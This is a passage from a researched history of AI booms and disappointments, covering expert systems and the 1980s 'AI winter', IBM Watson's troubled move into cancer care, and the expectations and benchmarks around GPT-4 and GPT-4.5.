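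Still, even at a generous $100,000 a head, 59 people would cost about $6 million a year, far less than either estimate of the savings. Maintenance did not make XCON a bad investment, but it did mean that a company needed a problem as large as DEC's to justify the effort, and few had one. Other reported successes are hard to check. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry observer's recollections, describes a United Airlines employee saying at a 1984 conference that a pricing system was gaining the airline over $100 million a year. The observer assumed this was a slip of the tongue. The standard demonstration program from Teknowledge, a leading vendor, chose wines using about 40 rules.

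### Tokyo and Washington

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. They would be designed around logical inference instead of arithmetic, and people would be able to talk to them in ordinary language. Feigenbaum told Americans that the project threatened their computer industry, as Japanese firms had already threatened their television and motorcycle industries, and called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. Britain responded to Japan with its Alvey project, and Europe responded with ESPRIT.

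The most ambitious American response was the Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983, run by the Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA. It added $1 billion to the agency's spending on computer research over ten years. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the plan as a pyramid, with chip manufacturing at the bottom, then faster computers, then AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. The machines were to run ten billion instructions a second and to see, hear, speak and think like a person. DARPA promised Congress direct military uses and picked a self-driving land vehicle as one test. The plan depended on the assumption that existing methods in vision, language and expert systems would work at full scale once the hardware was fast enough.

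### "The Dark Ages of AI"

Some researchers were already nervous. In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel at its conference in Austin, Texas, and AI Magazine printed the transcript as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). The chair, Drew McDermott of Yale (not John McDermott, the builder of XCON, who also spoke), described a worst case five years ahead in which Strategic Computing collapsed because its vehicles failed to drive, the Fifth Generation and every start-up failed, and researchers renamed their projects to get money. He thought this unlikely. He said some people called it the "AI Winter", so the name was evidently in circulation before the panel met. It played on "nuclear winter", the cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war.

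Popular histories usually credit the warning to Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, as *This week in The History of AI* does. Schank was on the panel, but Minsky was not. His name comes up only because the journalist Mitchell Waldrop had met him at a seminar that week.

Schank, also of Yale, dismissed the press as irrelevant and worried about large companies, which were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He predicted that when these groups produced little, company presidents would complain to senior Pentagon officials, and funding for real research would suffer. He admitted that he had over-promised too. Ten years earlier he had told a colleague that he could solve his research problems in ten years, and now he was unsure he could solve them in fifty.

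John McDermott disagreed. He expected that, as long as some systems proved useful, people with excessive hopes would become better informed rather than walk away. When an audience member asked him for examples of successful expert systems other than his own, McDermott named several but admitted that he did not know how much money they saved. Ronald Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, forecast a shake-out among companies and steady or rising government funding.

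### What the money bought

Ohlander was right about the companies but too hopeful about his own agency, DARPA, which gave up the land vehicle at the end of 1987. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office that year, cut AI funding. Barry Boehm replaced him in late 1989 and restored some of it after hearing from Feigenbaum and other leaders of the field.

Roland and Shiman, whose book DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised. They credit the programme with advances in other areas. By late 1989 the Sphinx system recognised a vocabulary of a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, at close to the speed of speech, though DARPA's speech systems still could not cope with noise or natural grammar. In 1991 an Intel machine that DARPA had paid for reached 8.6 billion arithmetic operations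 a second, roughly the speed the planners had wanted.

The fast hardware arrived, but it did not lead to intelligence as the original plan had expected. Most AI problems at the time had to be solved one step after another, while the new machines got their speed by doing many steps at once. Custom-built expert systems went into military and commercial use, but the general-purpose one that DARPA had hoped to reuse across tasks never worked. From 1991 the agency openly pursued fast computing for its own sake.

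Japan's project also ended in disappointment. Its engineers built computers with hundreds of processors and wrote the software to run logic programs on them, but they never produced the conversational machine. Japanese manufacturers showed little interest in the designs. In 1992, after spending a little over $400 million, the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

The market for Lisp machines began to collapse in 1987. These were expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the language of most AI research. Two of their makers, Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated, had come out of MIT. Sun and Apollo sold general-purpose workstations to far more customers, which spread the cost of designing a chip over more machines. If a design costs $20 million, a maker that sells 2,000 machines must recover $10,000 on each, while one that sells 50,000 needs only $400. The larger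 maker can also afford a new design sooner, so the specialized machine soon loses its speed advantage.

### Why the boom ended

Cheap workstations explain the decline of the Lisp machine makers, but not why customers lost interest in expert systems, since the software could move to the cheaper computers. IntelliCorp, one of the main vendors, converted its tool to run on PCs, so falling hardware prices should have helped it.

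Expert-system vendors sold "shells", inference engines with no rules in them, but most of the expense lay in collecting the rules. Senator notes that customers wanted systems with the knowledge already inside. Shells were meant to replace scarce experts, but companies that bought them had to hire new experts at wages the boom had pushed up.

Brittleness made this worse. When a system gave a wrong answer in a case its rules didn't properly cover, the usual fix was to add another rule, which also had to be maintained. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, begun in the 1980s, tried to avoid this by writing down everyday common sense, which he estimated would take about 2,000 person-years. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, but the program that would learn the rest by reading has not appeared.

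Inflated promises certainly contributed to the disappointment, and Senator thinks researchers should draw that lesson first, but they don't explain enough on their own. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as bold ideas of disputed practicality, went through university prototypes and reached the market through start-ups. Relational databases became standard in business, and Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful companies. If more firms had been able to keep an expert system running at a profit, the inflated promises would probably have done little harm. The promises mattered more in Washington because Congress had paid for what was promised, though budget cuts under President Reagan also reduced the programme's funding.

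The slump was long but uneven. By 2010, the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared in English-language books less than a third as often as at its 1980s peak, according to Google's count. But the 1991 model curriculum for computer science included AI among the subjects for every computer science student, and AI funding and publications in South Korea rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

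If-then rules also outlived the companies that sold them. Oracle and other database makers built rule processing into their products, where it could act directly on a company's records, which stand-alone expert systems had done badly. NASA's rule language CLIPS drew on a commercial shell. Expert systems had therefore failed as a product and an industry, but less so as a technique. The change of name had begun before the crash. In Austin in 1984, an audience member from one of America's fifty largest companies told Schank that his firm's AI group was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI".

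## IBM Watson after Jeopardy!, 2011–2022

IBM built Watson to play Jeopardy!, an American television quiz. Unlike expert systems, whose builders had to write down every rule, Watson took its facts from existing text, such as encyclopedias, dictionaries and newswire reports. In February 2011 it beat two of the show's greatest champions in front of millions of viewers. IBM then tried to sell it to hospitals, where it did far less well.

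### How Watson answered a clue

On Jeopardy!, the host reads out a clue and the first player to press a buzzer may answer. A correct answer adds the clue's value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so players must judge within a few seconds how sure they are. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that IBM's existing question-answering program, one of the best of its day, correctly answered only 13% of a sample of 500 clues.

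Watson first analysed the clue to determine what kind of thing the answer was, such as a country or a chess move. It then searched its stored text in several ways and collected several hundred candidate answers. Watson could discard wrong candidates later, but it could not answer correctly if the right one was missing. A quick check cut the list to about a hundred. For each remaining candidate, Watson searched again for passages containing both the candidate and the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence.

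One clue read "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and a stored passage reported that Ford had pardoned Nixon on that date. A scorer that counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon nearly the same score because the passage names both, while one that compares grammar scores Nixon higher because the clue refers to the person who received the pardon. Other scorers checked dates and geography. For a clue about the country with which Chile shares its longest land border, simple search favoured Bolivia because the news had often covered a border dispute, but the geographical evidence put Argentina first.

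A statistical model then combined the scores. IBM had trained it on old questions with known answers, which determined how much weight each score got. The result was a best answer and a confidence c, the estimated probability that it was correct. If a right answer gains G and a wrong one costs L, answering pays on average when

c·G − (1 − c)·L > 0, or c > L / (G + L).

On an ordinary clue, a right answer gains as much as a wrong answer loses, so the threshold for answering is a 50% chance of being right. Watson's actual threshold also depended on the scores and on what the other players might do. A machine that would get 40% of all clues right can be right 80% of the time if it answers only the half it is surest of, provided its confidence is perfectly reliable. By 2010, Watson was right about 85% of the time when it attempted 70% of the clues.

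Jeopardy! suited this method. Most clues have one short factual answer that somebody has already written down, and the show's archive gave IBM thousands of clues with answers for training and testing. IBM and the producers also agreed to leave out clues that relied on pictures or sound, or that the host had to explain.

Some of Watson's strength at Jeopardy! came from game strategy, which was separate from answering questions and would not help a doctor. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) describes the programs that chose clues, placed bets and set the buzzer threshold. In the paper's simulations, Watson won 50% of games with simple rules of thumb for these decisions and 70% with the full strategies.

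In the televised match Watson scored 77,147, against 24,000 for Ken Jennings and 21,600 for Brad Rutter. Two games are a small sample, but Watson had also won 39 of 55 practice games against strong former contestants the previous autumn.

### The move to medicine

On 17 February 2011, the day after Watson's last *Jeopardy!* broadcast, IBM and the speech-recognition company Nuance announced that they would develop Watson for diagnosis and treatment, and expected the first commercial products in 18 to 24 months (IBM, 2011). Robertson reported in *After 'Jeopardy!' win, IBM program steps out* (2011) that the medical schools at Columbia University and the University of Maryland had agreed to test it.

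Medicine lacked the conditions that had helped Watson win *Jeopardy!* The text was messier, there was no file of correct answers, and Watson's intended users already had a full day's work. IBM's own researchers recognised part of the problem. In *WatsonPaths*, Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) noted that a doctor's question often describes a patient and has no single fact to look up, so they built a version of Watson that first split the description into separate pieces of information.

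Watson's early medical work still relied on quiz questions. Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, list 5,000 questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a competition for physicians. A typical question describes symptoms and asks for the name of the syndrome. According to the same slides, doctors paste passages from older notes into hospital records, abbreviations vary, and lists of a patient's problems contradict themselves because few people delete anything.

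### The MD Anderson project

In October 2013, MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Houston, announced that it was using Watson in its "mission to eradicate cancer" (MD Anderson, 2013). Its Oncology Expert Advisor would read patients' records, weigh them against the medical literature, suggest treatments and match patients to clinical trials, starting with leukemia. The hospital told patients in a post, *The future of cancer treatment and research* (2013), that its doctors would soon be using the system.

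The system never went into clinical use at MD Anderson. In February 2017, *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures*, in The Cancer Letter, reported on an audit by the University of Texas, which the hospital is part of. The auditors found that the hospital had spent $62.1 million on the project and had skirted the university's purchasing rules. That sum covered only outside firms, not the hospital's own staff costs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership*. The trade site DOTmed also reported that fees were consistently just below the level that needed the board's approval, and that the hospital had spent $11.59 million in donations it had not yet received.

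IBM replied, correctly, that the auditors had assessed purchasing, "not the value or functionality" of the system. Engadget (2017) reports that the company also pointed to 90% accuracy in supporting lung cancer decisions. IBM called the project a success that MD Anderson could have taken further. But according to the technology magazine CIO, IBM had agreed with the university that the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use". MD Anderson had also changed its electronic records system in 2016, and nobody had connected the advisor to the new one. The $62.1 million spent is therefore clearer evidence of bad management than of bad software, though the software was also unfinished.

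Lynda Chin, who had led the project, later gave her account to the medical news site STAT, whose 2017 investigation appears in Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Her team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to read the records. She thought one hospital had too few patients even if Watson could read their records. Dividing 10,000 people with lung cancer by four stages, ten genetic types, three age groups and five treatments gives 600 groups of about 17 patients each, too few to tell which treatment works best for whom.

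### Watson for Oncology and its teachers

IBM's commercial product, Watson for Oncology, was a separate system. IBM developed it with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, and sold it in the United States and abroad. A user entered a patient's details, and the program marked treatments in green (recommended), orange (for consideration) or red (not recommended), with supporting articles.

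According to Scientific American, the cancer product's recommendations came entirely from training by a couple of dozen Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors. Its search engine supplied articles to accompany the recommendations, whereas on Jeopardy! Watson had used evidence from the text to choose its answers. As a result, a cited study could fail to fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a surgeon in South Korea, saw Watson recommend a drug for a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes and support it with a study of patients whose cancer had.

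IBM had in effect gone back to knowledge engineering. STAT's reporters watched five IBM engineers work with three oncologists to teach the program about bladder cancer. For patients whose tumours had survived six rounds of chemotherapy, the doctors had little evidence to go on, but they still had to pick a colour. The program was also hard to maintain, as XCON had been. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, recalled that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had changed within a week of one conference presentation, and that Watson could not change so fast.

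In July 2018 STAT published a second investigation, based on slides that a senior IBM health executive had presented the previous summer. The slides cited "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" (KFF Health News, *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients*). According to the slides, this happened because Watson was trained on a few hypothetical cases instead of real patients' data, and relied on a few specialists instead of guidelines (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*).

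According to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018), IBM maintained that the recommendations drew on data from real patients and that 230 hospitals used the product. IBM's account may be partly compatible with the use of invented cases, because the bladder cancer team planned to add real cases after the first sessions. Invented cases can also be useful, since old records teach doctors' old habits. But with either kind of case, Watson learned which treatment the specialists preferred and nothing about which patients lived longer. Several examples of bad advice don't establish an error rate, and Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, reported no harm to patients.

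### Agreement with tumour boards

Most of the published research on Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of cases in which its advice matched the doctors'. The doctors were usually a tumour board, a group of surgeons, oncologists and other specialists who meet to agree on a patient's treatment. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists results from India, Thailand and China, and *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* adds a study from Shanghai. The Danish figure comes from STAT's first investigation.

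| Country | Cancers compared | Concordance |
|---|---|---|
| India | Breast, lung, colon, rectal | 93%, 96.4%, 81.0%, 92.7% |
| Thailand | Nine types, 590 cases | 81% for past cases, 80% for new ones |
| China | Breast, lung | 79.0%, 96.9% |
| China (Shanghai) | Colorectal, 250 cases | 91% overall, 72% for stage II rectal |
| Denmark | Unpublished hospital study | About 33% |

Agreement rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies with 2,463 patients, and its main measure counted a match if Watson had marked the board's choice either green or orange. This rule is generous, because a program that lists more options will match more often. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of cancer software, reports that a different program, Lung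 Cancer Assistant, matched the recorded treatment exactly in 57% of cases, and in 79% when partial matches counted.

IBM was also involved in much of the research. Of the studies STAT examined in 2017, all but one had been run by a paying customer or written with help from IBM staff. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), which examined the system at a hospital in Bangkok, still had IBM employees among its co-authors.

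Even an independent study with a strict rule for counting agreement could not show that Watson helped patients. Suppose each of 100 patients has one best treatment, the board chooses it for 80 of them, and Watson agrees with the board in 80 cases. If Watson disagrees only in the 20 cases the board got wrong, and is right each time, it is 100% accurate. If it instead repeats all 20 of the board's mistakes and disagrees in 20 cases the board got right, it is 60% accurate. Concordance is 80% either way. At 100% concordance, Watson could not have improved any of the board's decisions.

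Low concordance is just as hard to interpret, because concordance mostly measures how closely local practice resembles that of Memorial Sloan Kettering, the New York hospital that trained Watson. In China the main reason for disagreement was cost, and in South Korea the national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer. The Danish doctors thought the program relied too heavily on American studies.

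Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, also examined the prognosis of gastric cancer patients. But their study was retrospective, which can mislead here because Watson may match the doctors more often on straightforward tumours, whose patients live longer anyway. A proper test would assign doctors or hospitals at random to work with or without the program, and then follow the patients. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, dismissed the demand that such a trial be run before the program was sold, asking whether anyone had run one for parachutes. A parachute's effect is obvious without a trial, but the difference between two chemotherapies may be a few months of life in some patients, which a doctor can't see without one.

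### What hospitals got from it, and the sale

At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing patients' details into Watson, much as MYCIN's users once had to. For a 73-year-old with lung cancer, Watson recommended a chemotherapy the oncologists had already chosen. One of them found the background articles reassuring but learned nothing new from the program. In Bangkok, doctors who had added their own guidelines saw little point in having Watson repeat them. Hospitals paid $200 to $1,000 per patient, according to Scientific American, and linking the program to their records cost extra.

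Some doctors did find Watson valuable. In India, S. P. Somashekhar said that for every case his hospital's tumour board discussed, there were five it had no time for, and Watson could recommend treatments for those in seconds. A South Korean hospital gave patients printed treatment options with the research behind them, and its junior doctors could use the same data to challenge their seniors. The strongest case for Watson came from a Mongolian hospital with no cancer specialists, where general doctors followed its advice almost every time. They may well have treated patients better as a result, though nobody had measured this, and they were also the doctors least able to spot a bad recommendation.

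In 2018 the physician Selanikio argued in *The Shaming of Watson* that the press had swung from praising Watson to calling it a failure, although the results were "undeniably promising". He has a point about the swing, since a product that passes on a leading hospital's preferences has some value where specialists are scarce. But IBM had sold Watson as much more than that. One sales representative told customers that it could find new approaches to cancer care, whereas STAT found that it created no new knowledge.

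By 2018 more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or cut back their cancer projects with Watson, according to the trade magazine MM+M. IBM had also spent about $4 billion on health data companies, which shrank under its ownership, according to *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall* in Telehealth and Telecare Aware. The health division brought in nearly $1 billion in revenue but made no profit. In 2022 IBM sold the division's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, which renamed it Merative.

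## GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, 2023–2025

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a language model called GPT-3.5. (GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is the kind of neural network these models use.) Millions of people tried ChatGPT, and many began guessing what the next model would do. GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, beat GPT-3.5 by so much on most tests that people came to expect a similar improvement from GPT-5. OpenAI spent almost two years trying to achieve that improvement, and named the resulting model GPT-4.5.

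### The rumours and the jump

Before GPT-4's release, a rumour spread that it would have 100 trillion parameters. A chart on social media showed it as an enormous circle beside a small dot for GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The number came from a 2021 Wired article, in which Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, said he had got it from talking to OpenAI. When the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman about the chart in January 2023, he called it "complete bullshit". He said people were "begging to be disappointed and they will be", because they expected an actual AGI and OpenAI did not have one.

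On the day of the release, Altman was still lowering expectations, writing that GPT-4 was flawed and seemed more impressive on first use than after more time with it. OpenAI never published the model's size. In the Fortune article *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, Kahn (2025) gives outside estimates of up to 1.8 trillion parameters, less than a fiftieth of the rumoured figure.

GPT-4 mostly did not disappoint, and its score on the MMLU benchmark shows why. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects, with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and GPT-4, released less than three years after GPT-3, scored 86.4%. GPT-4o, a faster successor from 2024, reached 88.7%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025.

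The later gains on MMLU were small partly because the test left little room for improvement. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, which is less than 7 points above GPT-4's score. No successor could have repeated the earlier jump, even if it had been far more capable.

OpenAI had also accurately predicted GPT-4's loss before training finished, by extending a scaling curve from models that used no more than a ten-thousandth of its computing power. This encouraged the belief that a larger model would bring a similar jump on schedule, although the curve predicted the loss, not the exam results.

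### The bar exam percentile

The most repeated claim about GPT-4 was that it had passed the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, enough to pass in every state that uses it. Half the marks in that exam come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two practical writing tasks.

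*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, by the MIT researcher Eric Martínez (*Artificial Intelligence and Law*, 2024), found that GPT-4's 90th-percentile ranking matched results from February sittings in Illinois. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many February candidates are retaking it after failing then. These repeat takers score well below the average candidate, so the same score ranks higher in February than in July.

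| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the written half |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | About 90th | Not estimated |
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The last step needs only arithmetic. Let f be the share of first-time candidates who fail. GPT-4's score is above the pass mark, so all of them rank below it. If they leave the group, the share of the remaining candidates below GPT-4 is

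P = (0.62 − f) / (1 − f).

With a failure rate of 27%, the share of passing candidates who scored below GPT-4 is 0.35 / 0.73, or about 0.48. GPT-4's answers are the same in every row of the table, but it ranks well above the middle of first-time candidates and just below the middle of those who go on to become lawyers.

The right comparison group depends on the claim. The claim that GPT-4 did better than nine in ten people who sat the exam was false for a normal July sitting. For comparing GPT-4 with practising lawyers, the people who passed are the better group, and the written half matters most because lawyers write for a living. Martínez also doubted the written scores because the graders had not followed the official procedures for marking essays, but he did reproduce the multiple-choice score.

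OpenAI had overstated GPT-4's rank among human test-takers, but the re-analysis hardly reduces the model's large improvement over GPT-3.5, which scored 213 and would have failed everywhere.

Within a week of GPT-4's release, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued that the model might have seen some test questions in training. They cited an experiment in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, but none of ten recent ones. Its training data mostly ended in September 2021, so it had probably memorised the old solutions. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that exams are a poor way to compare a machine with a professional, because little of a lawyer's work resembles answering exam questions.

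### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

Eight days after GPT-4's release, Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper concluding that the model could reasonably be viewed as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The researchers had used a text-only version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI.

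"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023) tested GPT-4 on unusual tasks, in a style the researchers compared to psychology. They did not rely on standard benchmarks because they could not see the training data and so could not rule out that GPT-4 had already seen the questions. One task was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code, and GPT-4 produced a crude but recognisable one. To check that it had not just copied a drawing, the researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked GPT-4 to restore it, and it put a horn on the head. They also asked for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail.

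This method can show that a model does something nobody had trained it to do, but not how often the model does it. The researchers chose the prompts and judged the answers themselves, and readers see mostly the examples they picked. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that big companies were using the format of a research paper for publicity, and noted that the paper calls its approach subjective and informal. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University and a prominent critic of language models, objected that nobody outside could check the claims without access to the model or its training data. Even paying customers couldn't repeat the unicorn test fairly because, according to a talk by Bubeck, the drawings got worse when OpenAI trained the model to be safer.

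Despite its title, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" described many of GPT-4's failures. When asked directly for the answer to sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, GPT-4 was right only 58% of the time, but it was almost always right when prompted to write down the intermediate steps. The paper concluded that the model was weak at planning ahead, since it produces one token after another and can't go back. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, addressed this weakness in September 2024.

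"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (2023) said GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early version of AGI, a claim that depends mostly on the word "early". Morris and colleagues, who favored precise definitions, also put the chatbots of 2023 on the lowest level of their AGI scale. The disagreement was less about what GPT-4 could do than about whether to call it AGI.

### Orion

After GPT-4, people waited for GPT-5, and Altman stopped discouraging them. Marcus, in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, lists some of Altman's hints. In 2023 he joked on Reddit that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, and in early 2025 he wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. OpenAI's code name for its next large model was Orion.

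In November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that employees who had tested Orion found it improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. They found it better at language but perhaps no better at coding. A few days later Bloomberg reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes, and that Google and Anthropic were also getting less than they wanted from their new models. Altman replied by posting "there is no wall". Both reports relied on anonymous sources, but the sources were describing the same model to different reporters, and OpenAI's later scores match most of what they said.

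In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS conference in Vancouver that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, and he called data the fossil fuel of AI. People quoted him as confessing that scaling had failed, though his argument was about the limited supply of data. The scaling laws of 2020 assumed plentiful data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that training text should grow roughly with the square root of computing power, so 100 times the computing power calls for about ten times the text. GPT-4's successors were approaching the point where there would not be enough good text. Sutskever suggested several ways forward, including training on text written by models and using more computing power when a model answers.

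That month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had made at least two large training runs for the project and that each had disappointed the company's researchers. A six-month run could cost about half a billion dollars in computing alone.

On 12 February 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, and that this would be its last model without a chain of thought, the intermediate steps of a reasoning model. GPT-5 would follow and combine the two kinds of model. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5, but that Orion's improvement was never large enough across the board to justify the name.

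This is the best evidence that GPT-4.5 was a letdown by OpenAI's own standard. It comes from unnamed people who had left the company, and OpenAI published no target to check it against. But it fits the reports from November, and it would explain why OpenAI gave its largest model a half number.

### What GPT-4.5 delivered

GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February 2025, with a more modest pitch than anything OpenAI had hinted at before. "This isn't a reasoning model and won't crush benchmarks," Altman warned, while praising it as the first AI that felt like talking to a thoughtful person. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

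| Benchmark | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (postgraduate science questions) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics contest) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (MMLU in several languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (paid freelance coding) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
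| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark in the table, sometimes by a wide margin. It quadrupled GPT-4o's score on the mathematics contest without extra thinking time, but o3-mini, a much smaller model, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 beat o3-mini on one of the two coding benchmarks and lost to it on the other, so either result alone would be misleading about which model was better at coding.

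GPT-4.5 also compared badly on price. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens therefore cost 22.5 cents on GPT-4.5 and 1 cent on GPT-4o. For mathematics, o3-mini gave better answers at an input price of $1.10 per million tokens, nearly 70 times less than GPT-4.5, although reasoning models also produce more tokens for each answer.

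The first version of OpenAI's safety document for the model, the system card (OpenAI, 2025), states that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" and that it performed below o1 and o3-mini on most of the tests for dangerous abilities. Within hours, according to Kahn, OpenAI deleted the statement that the model was not frontier, for reasons that are unclear. The card also reports METR's quick tests of an early version, which gave a time horizon of about 30 minutes and placed the model between GPT-4o and o1.

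OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to developers only briefly. It warned at launch that it might not keep offering such an expensive model, and in April 2025 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API that July and directed developers to the much cheaper GPT-4.1.

### The case for a wall

Marcus had been predicting something like this since his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. On the day of GPT-4.5's release, he called it mostly "a nothing burger" and GPT-5 "still a fantasy" in *Hot take*. He argued that scaling data and computing power is not a physical law, that the industry had spent half a trillion dollars on the hypothesis that it was, and that Orion, the biggest test of that hypothesis, had fallen short. Two weeks earlier, he had inferred from the name GPT-4.5 alone that Orion had not met expectations, since OpenAI had every incentive to ship a GPT-5.

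That inference was sound, and the former employees' account supports it. Some of his other evidence was weaker. He noted that shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI, fell 8.48% that day, but Nvidia had published its quarterly results the evening before. He also pointed out that GPT-4.5 still made things up, though it did so less than GPT-4o.

"Scaling has hit a wall" can mean that pretraining a bigger model on more data no longer brings the gains people had come to expect, or that AI progress as a whole is running out. Much of the quarrel came from switching between these meanings. Marcus argued mainly for the first, and wrote that "the death of pure scaling is not the death of AI". But readers who take "nothing burger" and "fantasy" at face value will expect the second.

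### The replies

OpenAI replied in its release post that models can be scaled in two ways. More pretraining gives a model broader knowledge and better intuition, and more training in reasoning teaches it to work through hard problems. OpenAI had scaled only pretraining for GPT-4.5. On this view, it was unfair to judge the model by mathematics and coding, where reasoning matters most, and a well-pretrained model would later make a better base for reasoning.

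The first half of that reply was already well supported in February 2025, since o1 and o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on those tasks. The reply is also a concession to Marcus, because if OpenAI had expected pretraining alone to produce GPT-5, it had learned, as he said, that pretraining alone was not enough.

The other reply was that GPT-4.5 had improved in ways that the usual benchmarks miss, starting with factual accuracy. On SimpleQA it gave false answers to 37.1% of the questions, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o and 44% for o1. The change was bigger on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, where accuracy rose from 28% with GPT-4o to 78% and the rate of invented answers fell from 52% to 19%. These are OpenAI's own tests, but the gains are large and are what more pretraining should produce, because a larger network can store more of its training data.

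GPT-4.5 still guessed when it didn't know an answer. Its right and wrong answers on SimpleQA add up to 99.6%, so it declined to answer only 0.4% of the questions. It made fewer mistakes because it knew more.

The evidence on tone is less clear. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to the cheaper GPT-4o on 57% of everyday queries and 63.2% of professional ones. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who liked GPT-4.5, posted five pairs of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 online without saying which model had written which. Respondents preferred GPT-4's answer in four of the five pairs.

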